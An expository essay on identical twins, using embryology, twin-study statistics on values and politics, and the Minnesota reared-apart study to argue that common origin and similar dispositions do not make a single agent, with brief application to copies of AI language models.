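# Identical Twins as a Test of Whether Shared Origin Makes a Single Agent

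## What identical twins can show about shared origin and separate agency

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg. They begin life with almost the same genome, usually grow up in the same home, and tend to resemble each other in ability and temperament as well as looks. Yet each twin decides and acts separately. Twins are therefore a test of the claim that beings with a common origin and similar dispositions make up a single agent, meaning something that has goals, makes decisions and acts on them.

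The claim matters most for minds that could exist in many copies, such as a human mind reproduced in a computer or an AI system that its developer runs thousands of times at once. Nobody has yet observed the first, and the second is only a few years old. Identical twins have existed for much longer, and researchers have followed some of them over whole lifetimes.

### How twins arise

Identical (monozygotic) twins come from a single zygote, or fertilised egg. The embryo divides in two between the first and fourteenth day after conception, according to *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017). Fraternal (dizygotic) twins come from two eggs fertilised by separate sperm. Like other siblings, they share on average half of the genes that vary between people.

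Textbooks use the membranes around identical twins to estimate when the embryo split, as the embryologist George Corner proposed in 1955. In this scheme, a split in the first three days gives each twin its own outer and inner membrane, a split in the second week leaves the twins sharing both, and a split after day 13 may stay incomplete, which produces conjoined twins. Yoon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis*, tested the proposal by sequencing DNA from 22 identical pairs and one set of triplets. A cell picks up roughly one new mutation each time it divides and passes it to all its descendants, so shared mutations show which cells came from the same early cell. In 3 pairs, each twin descended from a different early line of cells. In 10, one twin came wholly from one line and the other from both, and in the remaining 9 both twins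 had much the same mixture. The pattern correlated with whether the twins shared an inner membrane, as Corner would have expected, but not with whether they shared an outer one.

"Common origin" covers a range of cases even among identical twins, its most familiar example. All identical twins come from one egg, but in more than half of pairs, the twins descend from different early cells or from the same ones in different proportions. Their genomes also differ slightly. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* cites a study of 381 identical pairs in which co-twins differed by an average of about 5.2 early mutations, with no difference in some pairs and more than 100 in others. These are very small differences in a genome of about three billion letters.

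### The twin method

The English scientist Galton studied twins in *History of Twins* (1875) because his earlier evidence for inherited talent always met the same objection, that small, unrecorded accidents of life might explain everything. He wrote to twins and their relatives and received about eighty accounts of pairs who were closely alike. He wanted to know whether similar twins became less alike when their lives diverged, and whether dissimilar twins became more alike when raised the same way.

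Later researchers replaced the anecdotes with a comparison between identical and fraternal twins. An experiment to measure the influence of genes would vary how closely people are related and hold their homes constant. Researchers may not do that to children, but twin births come close to it naturally. Both kinds of twins share a womb, a birthday and usually a household, but identical twins have more of their genome in common. That is why *Mapping the heritability of disease*, like much of the field, describes twin studies as a natural experiment.

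The basic measure is the twin correlation, which is how closely co-twins' scores go together across many pairs. It is 0 if co-twins are no more alike than strangers and 1 if their scores go together perfectly. Researchers write rMZ for the correlation among identical twins and rDZ for fraternal twins. They use these two correlations to divide the differences between people in a population into three parts. Heritability is the share associated with genetic differences. Shared environment is the influences that make people raised together more alike, such as their parents' income. Non-shared environment is everything that makes identical twins raised together differ. *Developmental Language Disorder and Psychopathology* includes friendships, random biological noise during development and measurement error in this last part.

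The formulas follow from two assumptions, which Djordjevic, Zhurov and Richmond (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Contributions to Facial Morphological Variation*, state in a study of twins' faces. Identical twins are alike because of all their genes plus their shared environment, so rMZ = heritability + shared environment. Fraternal twins have the same shared environment but only half the genetic likeness, so rDZ = ½ heritability + shared environment. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half the heritability, and the rest is rearrangement:

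- heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ
- non-shared environment = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, shared environment is (2 × 0.25) − 0.45 = 0.05, and non-shared environment is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

The 0.55 is larger than the real difference between the twins because it includes measurement error. People who fill in the same questionnaire twice give slightly different answers. If their two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, even perfect duplicates would correlate at only about 0.80, and 0.20 of the 0.55 would be noise. Physical measurements have less error. In the study of faces, Djordjevic and colleagues estimated that errors from scanning and from marking points by hand made up about 6% of the variation.

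Heritability is also easy to misread. It concerns differences between people in one population at one time, and Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to estimate heritability* that an estimate may not apply to another place or period. Nor does it measure how "genetic" a trait is. The psychologist Turkheimer points out in *The Heritability of Everything* that having two arms has a heritability of 0. Genes build arms, but genetic differences explain almost none of the rare differences in how many arms people have. The method also assumes that the shared environment matters equally for both kinds of twins. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike, and the treatment affects the trait, the formulas count that effect as genetic.

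Most of the argument over twin studies concerns that last assumption, but it matters little for the question of agency. That question depends on how alike two people turn out when they share both a genome and a home, whichever of the two is responsible, and rMZ measures this directly. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues gathered virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins, which by the formulas gives a heritability of 0.60, a shared environment of 0.04 and a remainder of 0.36. The correlation varies widely between traits. Height is near the top, with Segal reporting a correlation of 0.93 among identical twins raised together, while many psychological traits fall well below the mean. Identical twins are much more alike than other siblings,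 but they are still well short of being duplicates.

### The argument from twins

The test that twins provide has a simple form:

1. If a common origin and similar dispositions were enough to make a single agent, each pair of identical twins would be one agent.
2. Identical twins have a common origin and similar dispositions.
3. Identical twins are two agents.
4. So a common origin and similar dispositions are not enough.

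People sometimes talk as if the third step were in doubt. An observer told Galton that twins she had met "seemed just like one person". In *"Which one are you" and other philosophical questions for twins explored*, Bartels interviewed Phoebe Weisiger-Vallas, a student, who said of herself and her identical twin, Callia, "We were the same thing at one point!" But the sisters chose different colleges, partly to avoid being taken for each other. Segal describes the careers of Victor and Vincent McKusick, identical twins from a farm in Maine. Victor became a founder of medical genetics, and Vincent became chief justice of the state's supreme court, where the rulings he made were his and not Victor's.

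In one of Galton's anecdotes, two schoolboy twins played tricks and would never admit which of them was guilty. One headmaster refused to flog the innocent for the guilty, and another flogged both. Neither man could tell which twin had done it, but the first man's scruple makes sense only if one boy was guilty and the other was not. The twins' resemblance hid the culprit, but it did not make their actions joint.

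The argument is valid, and it needs only one pair of twins who are separate agents. Its weak point is the word "similar" in the second step. Twins are only moderately alike, and a defender of the single-agent view can reply that two beings become one agent when their likeness passes some threshold that no twins reach. The argument therefore refutes only versions of the view that set the threshold low enough for twins to meet.

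Identical twins may be two agents because they are not fully connected, rather than because they are not exactly alike. They have separate bodies and senses, and they form separate memories from birth. If that separation makes them two, even perfect likeness would not make them one. Ordinary twins cannot show which explanation is right, because they are both imperfectly alike and imperfectly connected. Conjoined twins, who are more connected, and exact copies, which are more alike, come closer to settling the question.

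### Likeness, shared ends and single agency

The single-agent view is appealing partly because it conflates being alike, wanting the same outcome and being one agent. Each can occur without the others. Two parents who differ in temperament and politics may both want their child to be safe. They then have a shared end, meaning a single outcome that both want, but they are still two agents. The twins Luca and Jaime Quintana, whom Bartels also describes, told Wellesley College in their applications that it should accept both of them or neither. They shared the end of attending together, but they were still two applicants, and either could have gone back on the arrangement.

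People are misled most when two agents are alike but don't share an end. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant retells a remark attributed to Francis I of France about his rival, the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." ("Brother" was a courtesy between monarchs.) Both men wanted Milan. Each had the goal "that I hold Milan", but "I" referred to a different man in each case. Each goal was satisfied only if the man who had it held the city, so no settlement could give both of them the whole of it.

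A goal of this kind is self-regarding, meaning that it refers to its holder. Such a goal can be detected by replacing "I" with each holder's name and checking whether the two goals are still the same. "That the child be safe" stays the same for both people, while "that I win" becomes two different goals. Self-regarding goals need not conflict, since two people who each want to be healthy can both succeed. Kant told the story to argue against thinkers who wanted to base a universal moral law on everyone's desire for happiness. If each person pursues their own welfare, he argued, the wills of all have no single object, and any harmony between them is accidental.

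Making two agents more alike does not stop them from competing. If Francis I and Charles V had been exact duplicates, each would still have wanted Milan for himself. Galton's correspondence describes twin brothers who met a woman together and both fell in love with her immediately. One of them won her, although the other sometimes went courting in his place, and neither she nor her parents could tell the brothers apart. If their tastes had been less similar, they might not have competed for her.

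### Three questions for every case

Three questions apply to any pair that might seem to be one agent, such as twins, clones or copies: how alike they are, whether they share goals, and whether one's decision determines what the other does.

For the first question, researchers can use correlations when people receive scores. When people choose between options, the simplest measure is the match rate, which is how often two parties make the same choice when each faces the same question. This rate should be compared with the match rate for strangers. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, two strangers will match 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 for two yeses plus 0.2 × 0.2 for two noes). The second question requires the substitution of names just described.

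Matching behaviour does not answer the third question. Twins may order the same dish because they have the same tastes, without either order affecting the other, or because one follows the other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, faced this difficulty in records of 44,500 pairs of American twins. In 11.4% of same-sex pairs, both twins worked for the same firm, twice the rate among same-sex siblings who were not twins. When they left out pairs with an employer in common, the estimated heritability of the part of pay that depends on the firm fell from 0.21 to 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suspect that some of what looked like the effect of common genes was twins following each other into jobs. That would still be influence between two agents, since the second twin had to apply for the job and could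 have looked elsewhere. One party's decision settles what the other does only if the other has no separate decision to make, as when a person decides to clap and both hands move.

A pair of twins may also meet some of these criteria as a group. A plural agent is a group that has ends and makes decisions as a group, while its members remain agents too. Twins who jointly ran a business could form a plural agent while remaining two people.

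The same questions apply to AI systems. A language model is a program that produces text, and its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. A model copy, or instance, is one running process that uses a given set of weights. Each copy has its own context, which is the text it has before it, including instructions, conversation and notes. Copies of one model can be far more alike than any twins, because their weights are identical and already contain everything the model learned in training. What they share is closer to a whole upbringing than to a genome. Their contexts can still differ from the first line, for example when one copy is told to write a program and another is told to find the faults in it.

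## Twins raised together: how far their values agree

Twins can look alike and score alike on tests while wanting different things, so similarity in their goals matters most for agency. Psychologists call the broadest goals "values", which people treat as guides in life, such as security, pleasure or the welfare of others. Surveys of identical twins who grew up together show how much agreement on values comes from having almost the same genes and the same home.

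### Schwartz's model of values

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in very different societies recognise but rank differently. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, are easy to pursue together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

Two dimensions summarise the circle. The first runs from self-transcendence, or concern for others' welfare (benevolence and universalism), to self-enhancement, or the pursuit of one's own success and dominance (achievement and power). The second runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (conformity, tradition and security). The tenth value, hedonism, shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement.

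The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values indirectly. Each of its 40 items describes a person in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016) gives examples from a children's version with 30 items and eight values. A portrait for power describes someone who likes "to be in charge and tell others what to do", and one for benevolence describes someone who finds it very important to help the people around them. Some people rate every portrait highly, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores to show which values that person prioritizes.

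Most people agree on part of the ranking whether or not they are related. In this survey, children rated benevolence about 4.8 on average and power about 2.4, and their parents also put power last. A twin correlation leaves out this agreement because it measures whether co-twins depart from the average in the same direction and to a similar degree.

### Correlations for each value

Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, which leaves out values for which a study detected no genetic influence. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

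Studies vary in age group, questionnaire and result. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, Knafo and Spinath (2011) surveyed 271 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11. They estimated heritabilities of 28% to 55% for Schwartz's two dimensions of values and attributed the remaining differences to the non-shared environment. By the twin method's formulas, these estimates imply correlations of 0.28 to 0.55 between identical twins.

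Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath studied 399 German twin pairs of the same ages, 138 of them identical. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that the correlation between identical twins was highest for achievement (0.47) and benevolence (0.45) and lowest for security (0.19). They also surveyed the parents and found that children resembled them mainly because of shared genes. What parents passed on by other means explained very little of the differences between children.

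Younger children gave similar results. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of Israeli twins aged seven, 62 of them identical. Each child sorted 20 cartoons, with captions such as "to help others" and "to be rich and powerful", into five levels of importance. Only two cartoons could go in the top level, so a child could not call everything very important. Different experimenters tested the two twins separately so that neither could copy the other. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.45 for self-enhancement, 0.37 for conservation, 0.31 for self-transcendence and 0.19 for openness to change. Fraternal twins were just as alike on openness, at 0.20.

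These figures are imprecise because there were so few pairs. For self-transcendence, Uzefovsky and colleagues estimated a heritability of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 48%.

Adult twins do not agree much more closely. Schermer, Vernon and colleagues (2011), in *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality*, asked Canadian twins, mostly young adults, to rank two lists of 18 values by importance. Among 93 identical pairs, the correlations ran from 0.37 for enjoyment to 0.68 for prosocial values, with the other five scales between 0.43 and 0.53. The paper also summarises an earlier survey of Australian adults with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Nine of the ten values showed a genetic effect, with heritabilities from 10.8% to 38%. Achievement showed none, yet it was the value on which the German children resembled their twins most. Samples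 of this size are too small to rank the values reliably, so the general level of the correlations is the safer result.

### From correlation to agreement

A correlation of 0.5 does not mean that twins agree half the time. To get a match rate, suppose that a yes-or-no question splits the population evenly, and that each person's answer depends on an underlying leaning that follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. Everyone whose leaning is above average answers yes. If the leanings of co-twins correlate at r, then:

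match rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula for the match rate can be derived geometrically. If one twin's leaning is X, the other's is rX + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is a separate influence. X and Z are independent and both normal, so plotting each pair of twins with X on one axis and Z on the other gives a round cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. A straight line through the centre divides the pairs in which the first twin answers yes from those in which that twin answers no, and a second line does the same for the co-twin. Pairs that disagree lie in the two wedges between the lines. The lines meet at an angle of arccos(r) radians, so the wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the cloud and the match rate is 1 − arccos(r)/π.

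When the correlation r is 0, the lines cross at right angles and twins agree 50% of the time, as strangers would. When r is 0.5, the lines cross at 60 degrees and twins agree 67% of the time. Near-perfect agreement requires an extremely high correlation. Twins would still disagree on about one question in seven when r is 0.9, and on about one in 22 when r is 0.99.

These rates are for questions that split people evenly. If 90% of people answer yes, strangers match 82% of the time, and twins whose leanings correlate at 0.5 match about 86% of the time. The rates also assume that the answer depends entirely on the value in question. Answers to real questions also depend on other things, such as what the respondent knows about the subject, so agreement on any one question may be lower.

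Unreliable questionnaires, by contrast, make twins look less alike than they are. A questionnaire's reliability is the correlation it would have with a second, equally good version of itself, and dividing the twin correlation by this number corrects for the unreliability. Across the eight values in the German survey, the correlation between identical twins in the researchers' model averaged about 0.35 and the reliability about 0.71, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.49. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath corrected each value separately and got an average of 0.50. The correction raises the match rate from 61% to 67%.

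The table applies the formula to the correlations for the 138 identical pairs. The corrected correlations are 1 minus the corrected non-shared environment.

| Value | Correlation | Match rate | Corrected correlation | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 66% | 0.62 | 71% |
| Benevolence | 0.45 | 65% | 0.59 | 70% |
| Power | 0.40 | 63% | 0.59 | 70% |
| Conformity | 0.39 | 63% | 0.52 | 67% |
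| Self-direction | 0.37 | 62% | 0.69 | 74% |
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 58% | 0.33 | 61% |
| Stimulation | 0.26 | 58% | 0.46 | 65% |
| Security | 0.19 | 56% | 0.23 | 57% |

The correction can give too high a figure. Researchers often estimate reliability from internal consistency, which is how well the items on a scale agree with each other. In the Canadian study, the prosocial scale had an internal consistency of 0.52, while identical twins correlated at 0.68. Dividing 0.68 by 0.52 gives 1.31, which is impossible for a correlation. Schermer and colleagues point out that ranking lowers the agreement between items, since moving one value up the list pushes another down. Internal consistency evidently underestimated the scale's reliability.

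The corrected figure is better for comparing lasting dispositions, and the uncorrected one is better for predicting choices. A person who wavers between two options still chooses one, so if twins waver independently, their choices will match less often than their dispositions suggest. Even the highest heritability in Twito and Knafo-Noam's review, 85.7%, would give a match rate of only about 83% if genes alone made twins similar.

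### Morals, politics and religion

Values are abstract, and twins might agree more on specific moral and political questions. In 2025 the psychologist Timothy Bates published a twin study of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The sample had 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from Australia (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*). They answered the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, whose nine items appear in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Five items measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's well-being. One of these is the statement that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good.

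Bates estimated a heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence, 42% for instrumental harm and 52% for utilitarian views overall, and found very little effect of shared environment. The correlations between identical twins must therefore have been close to those figures, which gives match rates of about 70%, 64% and 67%. The genetic influences on the two parts of the scale, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, were largely independent.

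Other measures of morality have given weaker results. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only previously published direct test found little genetic influence on moral judgments. That test used Moral Foundations Theory, which traces these judgments to intuitive concerns such as care and loyalty.

Twins are more alike in their politics. The Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale asks people to circle "yes", "no" or a question mark for short phrases such as "Death penalty" and "School prayer". *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) cites a large Australian survey that used a version of this scale. Identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women, which gives match rates of about 70% and 72%. Correcting for the original scale's reported reliability of 0.94 would raise these rates only to 72% and 74%. Correcting for the 0.81 reported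 for a shorter version would raise them to 77% and 79%.

Some of the highest correlations come from research on two political attitudes. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, convention and collective security. One item that measures it is "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." Social dominance orientation is a preference for a hierarchy of groups that favours one's own. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier study that combined twins' own answers with ratings by people who knew them, so that the researchers could remove random errors and the biases of individual raters. Identical twins then correlated at 0.88 for authoritarianism and 0.66 for social dominance. At those correlations, they would match on 84% and 73% of evenly split questions.

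People who have no common origin can also agree this closely. Kandler, Instinske and Bell cite a meta-analysis in which partners in couples correlated at 0.58 on political values. Schwabe and colleagues cite pooled results for conservatism in which genes account for 40% of the differences and shared environment for 18%, which together imply the same correlation for identical twins. The measures differ, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, partners from different families can be about as alike in politics as identical twins, partly because people choose partners who resemble them, and nobody concludes that such a couple is a single agent.

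The home matters most for religious values. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood. The heritability of religious values rose from 29% to 41%, while the effect of shared environment fell from 44% to 37%. Adding heritability and shared environment gives correlations between identical twins of 0.73 in adolescence and 0.78 in young adulthood, or match rates of 76% and 78%. In their own sample of seven-year-olds, children from religious families valued conservation more and openness to change less than other children did. Children that young have little say in how religious their family is, so the researchers concluded that religion had probably shaped the values.

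In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) found that political personality shares some genetic influences with trust and altruism. Twins who agree about politics may therefore be more likely to also agree about altruism, and a long list of matching opinions may reflect a smaller number of underlying similarities.

### Whether similar treatment explains the likeness

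The usual objection to twin studies applies to values too: heritability estimates are too high because identical twins are treated more alike than fraternal twins. Identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to have the same friends, wear the same clothes and be mistaken for each other.

A modest difference in treatment between identical and fraternal twins could raise the estimate of heritability from 0.30 to 0.50. Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some value and fraternal twins at 0.25. The standard formulas give a heritability of 0.50 and a shared environment of 0. But if being treated more alike had added 0.10 to the identical twins' correlation, they would have correlated at only 0.40 without it. The heritability would then be 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30, and the shared environment would be (2 × 0.25) − 0.40 = 0.10.

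*Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that culture passed down in families can produce the same pattern of resemblance as genes. If it does, researchers need data on separated families, such as those with adopted children, to tell the two apart. *Missing compared to what?*, a critique of heritability research, includes studies of twins' social attitudes among its examples.

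There is also recent evidence that being a twin matters in itself. Kandler, Instinske and Bell analysed 1,198 complete pairs of German twins aged 14 to 29, along with their parents and other siblings. For both authoritarianism and social dominance, they found environmental influences that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings. They had expected family influences to fade with age, but for authoritarianism the influence specific to twins was larger in adulthood than in adolescence. This effect also makes fraternal twins more alike, so it is different from the objection about unequal treatment, but it is further evidence that twins' likeness has sources other than genes and parents.

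In the example, identical twins correlate at 0.50 and disagree on a third of evenly split questions, whether the heritability is 0.50 or 0.30. If anything, the objection strengthens the case that twins are separate agents, because it would mean that they still disagree often despite having the same genes, the same home and extra pressure from parents, teachers and friends to hold the same opinions.

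Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) used these differences in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*, a study of 1,264 Norwegian twins that tested whether schooling and authoritarian attitudes remain linked after controlling for genes and shared upbringing. The method needs co-twins who differ in education, because researchers can't learn how schooling and attitudes affect each other from a pair who match on both.

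### Similar values and separate ends

Two people can give matching answers on a values questionnaire and still want different outcomes. Some values describe the same goal even when "I" is replaced with each holder's name. If both twins believe that everyone's well-being matters equally, as in the items on impartial beneficence, they have the same goal. Benevolence is less clear, because the portrait describes someone who wants to help "the people around him". Twins who live together have mostly the same people around them, but if one moves to another city, the same value will lead them to help different people.

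Power and achievement, both self-regarding values, are among the values on which twins resemble each other most. Achievement had the highest correlation among the German children, and self-enhancement, which combines power and achievement, had the highest among the Israeli children. Twins who both gave a 6 to the portrait of someone who likes to be in charge would count as a perfect match in the survey, but they could not each be in charge of the other.

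## Twins raised apart: similar lives without any contact

Twins who grow up together can copy each other and coordinate, so their similarity may come from contact as well as from genes and upbringing. A small number of identical twins grew up in different families, some without knowing they had a twin. When twins who have never met make the same choices, neither can have copied the other.

### The Jim twins

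Jim Lewis and Jim Springer, the best-known pair, went to different families in 1940, at four weeks old. They grew up 45 miles apart in Ohio and met in 1979, at 39. Time's *Exploring The Traits of Twins* reported that both drove the same model of blue Chevrolet, chain-smoked Salems, chewed their fingernails and had owned dogs named Toy. Both had taken holidays on the same three-block strip of beach in Florida. They scored almost identically on tests of traits such as self-control and sociability. In *Common Misconceptions About Twins (And What They Reveal About Us)*, the philosopher de Bres adds that each man had married a Linda and then a Betty, had named a son James Alan, worked in security and did woodwork in his garage at weekends.

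Stories like this make some people doubt that anyone chooses freely. If genes shape character and character shapes behaviour, it can seem that neither Jim decided anything. De Bres, who has a twin, thinks everyday freedom is enough. Whether or not people have free will, a gene that inclines two men towards woodwork is one cause of two separate hobbies, since each man still has to take up woodwork himself.

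### The Minnesota study

The Jims' story inspired the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, according to *Born Together—Reared Apart*, a history of the project by Segal, one of its researchers. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard began the study at the University of Minnesota in 1979. Over two decades, his team gave each of 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs a week of psychological and physiological tests. The psychologist Joseph (2022) reports in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ* that most of the twins volunteered in response to media appeals or coverage, and that about three-quarters came from the United States or England.

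*Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) compared 44 identical pairs raised apart with 217 identical pairs raised together. Half of the separated pairs had parted by about ten weeks of age, and the median time before they first met again was 33.8 years. Across the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the median correlation was 0.49 for identical twins raised apart and 0.52 for those raised together. For fraternal twins, the medians were 0.21 apart and 0.23 together.

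Growing up together made the largest difference to social closeness, or warmth towards other people, where the correlation was 0.57 for identical twins raised together and 0.29 for those raised apart. Tellegen and colleagues suggested that children pick up their own family's norms of friendliness. On stress reaction, the separated twins were more alike, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.52 for those raised together. Individual gaps like these are hard to interpret because, with 44 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

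The study's most cited article, *Sources of human psychological differences* (Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues, 1990), extended the comparison to interests and attitudes. By then the team had 56 identical pairs, many of them from the earlier sample. The table gives the correlations as Joseph reproduces them, with match rates for evenly split questions.

| Measure | Raised apart | Raised together | Match rate, apart | Match rate, together |
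|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality (Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% | 66% |
| Personality (California Psychological Inventory) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 66% | 66% |
| Occupational interests | 0.39 | 0.48 | 63% | 66% |
| Religiosity | 0.49 | 0.51 | 66% | 67% |
| Traditional moral and family values | 0.53 | 0.50 | 68% | 67% |

On these figures, sharing a home makes identical twins very little more alike. But twins in both groups are only moderately alike, much as twins raised together are in their values, and separated twins would still disagree on about a third of evenly split questions. Measurement error explains little of this disagreement. When people took the personality questionnaire twice, 30 days apart, their scores had a median correlation of 0.89. Dividing the separated twins' correlation of 0.49 by 0.89 to correct for this error gives 0.55, which raises their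 match rate from 66% to 69%.

### Common causes and coordination

Two people's choices have a common cause when something else, such as shared genes or a shared culture, inclines both of them the same way. Their choices are coordinated when one person's choice depends on the other's, or when both carry out a decision they made together. Both a common cause and coordination can produce matching behaviour, but only coordination could make that behaviour a joint act.

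A simple way to distinguish similarity from coordination is to ask whether one twin would respond if the other changed course. If Jim Lewis had given up Salems in 1970, Jim Springer would have kept smoking them, because he did not know Lewis existed. Frederick and Peter, a British pair described by the twin researcher James Shields in 1962, grew up in different households in the same town and later went into business together. If Frederick had left the business, Peter would have had to respond.

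One twin's choice can still help predict the other's. At a correlation of 0.49, someone who knows how one twin answered an evenly split question can guess the other's answer correctly 66% of the time instead of 50%. But persuading the first twin to switch answers would not change the second twin's answer, and would only make the guess less reliable. The same is true of copies of a language model that agree without exchanging messages.

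The test needs care when people plan ahead. Two friends who agree to meet at noon may both turn up even if they can't reach each other that morning. If one decides to stay at home, the other will still go, so their choices look like effects of a common cause. But the choices are coordinated, because both friends would have come at one o'clock if they had agreed on that instead. Twins separated as infants never had a chance to agree on anything.

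It can also be difficult to apply in retrospect. Another of Shields's pairs, Herbert and Nicholas, grew up apart and met only occasionally. In December 1956, when they were 22, Nicholas visited Herbert in hospital, where doctors were treating him for psychosis, and was found crying that evening. Two weeks later Nicholas began to talk unintelligibly and was himself admitted to a mental hospital. Doctors diagnosed both twins with schizophrenia. They may have shared an inherited vulnerability, the shock of the visit may have set off Nicholas's illness, or both may be true. Nobody can tell from the case history whether Nicholas would have fallen ill if Herbert had stayed well.

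### Coincidences in a long search

The list of things the Jims had in common is less remarkable than it looks, because researchers and reporters had so many facts to search. Segal's history of the study has a chapter called "15,000 Questions × 137 Pairs". If two unrelated men had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an uncanny match on each question, they should have about 15 such matches over 15,000 questions. Across the 137 pairs, the study asked about two million questions, so a one-in-a-million match should have come up about twice by luck. Popular accounts repeat the matches and leave out the far longer list of answers that differed.

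Genes cannot directly explain some of the Jims' matches. The twins' adoptive parents chose the name Jim, and other people named the women the twins married. James, Linda and Betty were common names among Americans of their generation. Two Ohio men of the same age would also have seen the same advertisements and chosen from the same cars and cigarettes.

To measure how much of the twins' similarity exceeds chance, researchers could randomly pair unrelated men of the same age and region, ask them the same questions, and count their matches. A few shared names and brands would be unsurprising, and only the twins' additional matches would need explaining. Fraternal twins raised apart are an even better comparison because they have also been through adoption and reunion. Segal reports an informal comparison of this kind, in which researchers took unposed photographs of every pair on the first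 day of testing. Identical twins stood in similar ways, while fraternal twins did not.

The correlations in the table avoid the problem of selective searching because they are based on the same scales for every pair and count differences as well as matches. They are much better evidence than the anecdotes, provided the twins really were apart and were not unusually alike to begin with.

### Joseph's criticisms and the Minnesota replies

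Joseph disputes both conditions. Three earlier studies of twins raised apart, published between 1937 and 1965, gave detailed histories of 75 identical pairs. A third of the pairs were at least a year old when they separated. Three-quarters had contact while growing up, and 23% lived together again for at least a year or grew up next door to each other. Joseph (2020) describes each pair in *The Lives of “Separated” MZ (Identical) Twin Pairs*. Bertram and Christopher lived next door to each other with two aunts and were "constantly in and out of each other's houses". Timothy and Kevin lived a few roads apart, wore the same clothes, went to the same school and worked in the same glass factory until they were 36. The twins in both pairs could easily have copied each other.

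The Minnesota researchers published only a few case histories, but their averages suggest that their twins were more separate than those in earlier studies, though Joseph assumes they were not. In the 1990 sample, identical twins had on average spent about five months together before separating and 30 years apart before their first reunion. But their total contact averaged 112.5 weeks, and one pair's came to 1,233 weeks, or more than 23 years. Many pairs had therefore got to know each other before the researchers tested them.

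Bouchard (2023), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, replies that the study concerned twins who grew up apart and did not require that they had never met. Some pairs had more contact than others, so researchers could check whether contact made twins more alike. He argues that it did not. In one collection of earlier cases, IQ scores correlated at 0.76 for the 39 most separated cases and 0.75 for all 82. A Swedish study found that neither age at separation nor years apart predicted how similar twins were.

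These replies are fairly convincing for IQ, but adults may influence each other's habits and opinions more easily than their test scores. In Segal's survey of reunited twins, about 80% of the identical twins felt closer to or more familiar with their twin than with a best friend. A pair who had spent two years in each other's company might well have become more alike in their religious or political views.

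Recruitment is the other difficulty. Twins could volunteer only if they knew about each other, and some found each other because they were alike. Joseph gives the example of Jerry and Mark, two firefighters from New Jersey. Segal describes how both drank Budweiser and held the can with a little finger underneath. A sample that gains pairs this way will overrepresent similar twins.

Bouchard's team had planned for this by also testing fraternal twins raised apart. If recruitment or the choice of adoptive homes explained the likeness, separated fraternal twins should have been about as similar as identical ones. Their personalities were much less similar, with a median correlation of 0.21, against 0.49 for identical twins. The comparison may not remove the bias completely, because strangers are more likely to mistake identical twins for each other and so bring them together.

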